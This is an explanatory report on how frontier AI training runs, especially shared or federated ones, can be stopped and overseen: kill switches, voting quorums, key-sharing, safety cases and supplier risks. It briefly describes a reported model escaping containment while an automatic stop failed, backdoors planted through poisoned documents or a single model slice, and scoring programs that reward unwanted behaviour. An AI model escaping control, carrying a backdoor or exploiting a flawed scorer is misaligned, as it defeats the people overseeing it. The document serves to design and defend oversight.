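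Agora's gatekeeping service offers a weaker control, since it could refuse new machines. The run lost about 15 machines a day, so refusing new ones would shrink it only over weeks.

### Stopping a run with one owner

A single developer can act much faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from research to public release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes its central system for stopping models. The system is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including attempts generated for reinforcement learning, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails.

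The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI expects teams to pause a job if nobody has cleared an alert within 30 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a September incident in which the alert worked but the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

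A halt can fail even under a single owner, but that organisation can then find out why, repair the halt and test it again on all its machines.

### Who could stop a shared run

In a consortium, several parties could give an order to stop, but each has only part of the necessary control.

| Who gives the order | What they can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | New rounds and official releases | Training by participants who already hold the whole model |
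| Validator | The use of further updates | Training under another validator |
| Owner of a data centre | The machines it hosts | Machines elsewhere |
| Participants, acting together | Training, if enough of them leave | Use of copies that others have downloaded |
| A government | Companies and machines within its reach | Those in other countries |

The coordinator of an ordinary federated run is in the strongest position, because it must combine the participants' updates to produce each new version of the shared model. But participants work alone between exchanges, so an order sent only with the next exchange could take about 21 minutes to reach everyone in a run like Covenant-72B and 45 minutes in one like INTELLECT-1. A separate emergency channel would be faster if every participant's software monitored it.

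The members also have to decide how many of them it takes to order a stop. Suppose a consortium has ten members, two of whom are hostile and never support a justified stop. In an emergency, each of the other eight has a 70% chance of responding in time and agreeing to stop.

| Votes needed to stop | Can the two hostile members stop the run alone? | Chance of stopping in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
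| 1 | Yes | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | No | 99% |
| 6 | No | 55% |
| 8 | No | 6% |

A majority rule fails almost half the time here. A quorum of three is much safer and still prevents the two hostile members from stopping the run whenever they like. These figures assume that members respond independently, and every rule would do worse if all the members were asleep at the same time.

It makes sense to require more votes for restarting than for stopping. An unnecessary stop wastes some hours of computing, since training can resume from the last checkpoint, while the harm from a failed stop may have no such limit. But repeated stops can become sabotage, so a consortium could let any one member pause the run for a day, a limited number of times, and require three votes to extend the pause. Emergency stops also need a faster procedure than ordinary rule changes. A waiting period of a day or two, like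 the one Bittensor plans for proposals, protects members from hasty changes but would be too long in an emergency.

Key-sharing can let software enforce these rules. A cryptographic key is a secret number that software can require before it acts. Key-sharing can divide the key into ten pieces so that any three are enough to use it and any two reveal nothing about it. If each member holds one piece, any three members can issue a valid stop order, and neither the coordinator nor an intruder on its server can forge one with fewer than three pieces.

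A stronger design requires a quorum to continue the run. For example, the participants' software could require signed permission from eight of the ten members each day before starting another round. Any three members could then stop the run by withholding their signatures, and a broken connection would also stop it. OpenAI's system follows a similar principle, since output stops if the system fails.

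If a training run needs signatures from eight of its ten members each day to continue, it will sometimes stop by accident. With ten honest members who each sign on time with probability 95%, this would happen on about 1% of days. If two members were hostile and never signed, all eight others would have to sign, and the run would stop on about a third of days. The agreement would need a way to replace members who repeatedly fail to sign, but the remaining members could also use it to remove a dissenter.

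Keys also restrict only the software that checks them. A participant who holds the whole model can delete the check and continue training alone or with others who do the same. A rule on keys is therefore most effective when the participants lack something they need for training, such as one slice of the model. No arrangement of keys can stop people from using a model whose parameters are already public.

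Even in ordinary times, someone must decide whether the run should continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a complete argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. In a consortium whose members keep their data private, the coordinator could not write one alone. Each member would have to document its own contribution, and someone would have to take responsibility for the claim that the combined model is safe, because showing that each contribution is safe does not prove that the combined model is.

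### The case for shared training

Long argues that his scheme would reduce the overall risk from frontier models despite the No-Off Problem. His company builds such systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument deserves consideration on its merits.

Long's argument for shared training starts with the power of the companies that now control frontier models. For example, he argues that if most students learn from AI tutors based on a few models, the owners of those models will influence how students think about disputed questions, such as whether it is bad for a few companies to dominate a market. Students have traditionally heard competing views from many teachers and books. Long adds that companies now neglect safety for fear of falling behind their rivals. He argues that if a shared network had more computing power than any single company, cooperation would become the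 better strategy and the pressure to race would ease.

How shared training affects oversight of frontier models depends on how much computing power a network can gather. Long points out that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times the power needed for the 350,000 AI chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. But electricity is a misleading measure because AI equipment costs far more per watt. According to Epoch AI, all of Bitcoin's equipment is worth about as much as a single one-gigawatt AI site. Even a very large network might therefore be just one more competitor among frontier developers.

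Participants can share the computation without sharing the power, as Covenant-72B showed. Under Long's scheme, participants would each own part of the model, but those with the most chips would own the most and, as Long acknowledges, have more influence. A country with few chips could take part without building its own data centre, which is more than it can do now, but it would own only a small share of the model.

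A US government order in June 2026 illustrates the argument about power. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, reports for DW that the government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were then three days old. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company suspended access for all customers to ensure compliance. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

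Anthropic said it understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company's own tests had found only minor vulnerabilities, which it did not think justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June after working with the company for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide.

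This showed users outside the United States that a foreign government could take away a tool they relied on. No government could have withdrawn Covenant-72B in the same way, because anyone can keep a copy. But oversight also worked as the three premises describe. The government knew whom to write to, and access ended within days of the models' release. If the danger had been real and serious, the order's speed and reach would have been its main merits. People's views of shared training may depend largely on whether they are more afraid of governments and companies misusing the power to withdraw a model or of nobody having it.

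Long also argues that openness would prevent hidden faults. If the design and the mix of training data are public, users can find out what went into a model instead of trusting a company. This is an advantage in a run like Covenant-72B, where everyone could read the assigned text and the updates. But Long overstates it by saying that openness removes the entire risk of poisoned models. A participant can send an update that does not come from the published text, and a few hundred unnoticed documents can introduce a backdoor.

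Long also argues that his scheme would make misuse harder. Anyone who downloads a complete model can train away its safeguards, but under his scheme nobody could download one, and the owners would have to agree to any change. The scheme would also keep the parameters from independent inspectors, though. Unless it made an exception for them, they could only ask the model questions and couldn't run the backdoor scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, which needs the model's files.

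Access to private data is a simpler benefit. Kryś and colleagues mention private conversations, car data and camera recordings, which their owners hesitate to hand to an AI company. Training on this data where it is stored could produce models that fit local conditions better. MELLODDY is good evidence that competitors will cooperate on these terms and gain from it. Because the coordinator cannot see the data, the benefit is greatest for specialised models that each member can test on its own records.

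### Joint international projects

Because data need not cross borders, shared training could also help countries build models together. *Project Tapestry* (2026) is an attempt at this by the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations. The Alliance wants institutions and countries to train one open model together, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. It planned a founding workshop in Paris in May 2026 to settle the architecture and priorities, and describes Tapestry as an open effort rather than a finished system.

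Under the plan, each member's raw data stay on its own machines. Each member can then train its own version of the shared model to follow its own values and rules, without changing the shared version. This avoids most of the conflict over whose preferences the shared model learns, much as the private heads did for the drug companies.

Shared training leaves open who is responsible for the common model. If each country adds its own safeguards, the common model may have none, and anyone who downloads it can use it without them. The participating countries would need to agree on at least a few rules for the common model, such as refusing to help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and test that it follows them before every release.

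Supporters of joint projects hope members would also check one another. Rival countries have good reason to look for faults in each other's contributions, perhaps better reason than a company has to look for its own. But if each country keeps its data within its borders, members cannot read each other's text or repeat each other's training. They could still compare updates, test each combined model and keep their own copies of the checkpoints. If they trained on a public portion of the data first, they could check that stage more strongly by repeating randomly chosen steps of one another's work.

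A joint project could also divide the model so that each member holds a slice and no member can run it alone. Every member would then have a veto over its use. If five members were each online 99% of the time, the model would be available about 95% of the time. But a veto over use does not protect the members from sabotage. Ersoy and colleagues planted a backdoor from a single slice, so members would still need to test the assembled model together. Someone might copy the model during those tests, and the members would then lose their veto.

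### Developers that use many suppliers

A company that trains its model alone may still depend on many outsiders. It may buy text from publishers, pay contractors to compare answers, and buy environments for reinforcement learning, which are practice tasks with a program that scores the model's attempts. Several of the findings about participants in shared training also apply to these suppliers.

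A text supplier's size is a poor indicator of the damage it could do, because the number of documents needed to plant a simple backdoor stays nearly constant as the training set grows. A developer that buys text and inspects only its largest suppliers could easily miss a poisoned delivery from a small one.

When a company pays contractors for feedback, it has to decide whose preferences count. If it pools all their comparisons, the contractors who complete the most have the most influence, much as weighting participants by how much data they contribute favours the largest one. If the company records which group each comparison came from, it can check how well the model serves each group and try other ways of combining the comparisons.

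Environments need particular care, because the supplier may write both the task and the program that scores it. In the experiments of Blagoev and colleagues, hostile participants who did not control the scoring still spread slogans and malicious code by attaching them to correct answers. A supplier that controls the scoring could reward unwanted behaviour directly, or do so by accident through a badly written test. The developer can rescore a sample of attempts with its own program and have a separate model read whole attempts, not only the final results.

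A single developer has a large advantage over a consortium because it can keep all data and records and let its inspectors examine any supplier's material. If it records which supplier's material it used at each step, it can trace a fault by repeating the run with half of the remaining suspects left out each time. If one of 200 suppliers caused the fault, identifying that supplier takes about eight repeat runs. But a developer that mixes all deliveries together without labels can trace faults hardly better than a coordinator using secure aggregation.

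If an environment runs on a supplier's servers, the model is acting on machines the developer does not control, and anything it has started there may continue after its output stops. The developer should have the right to end those processes and should include the supplier's machines when it tests its emergency stop.
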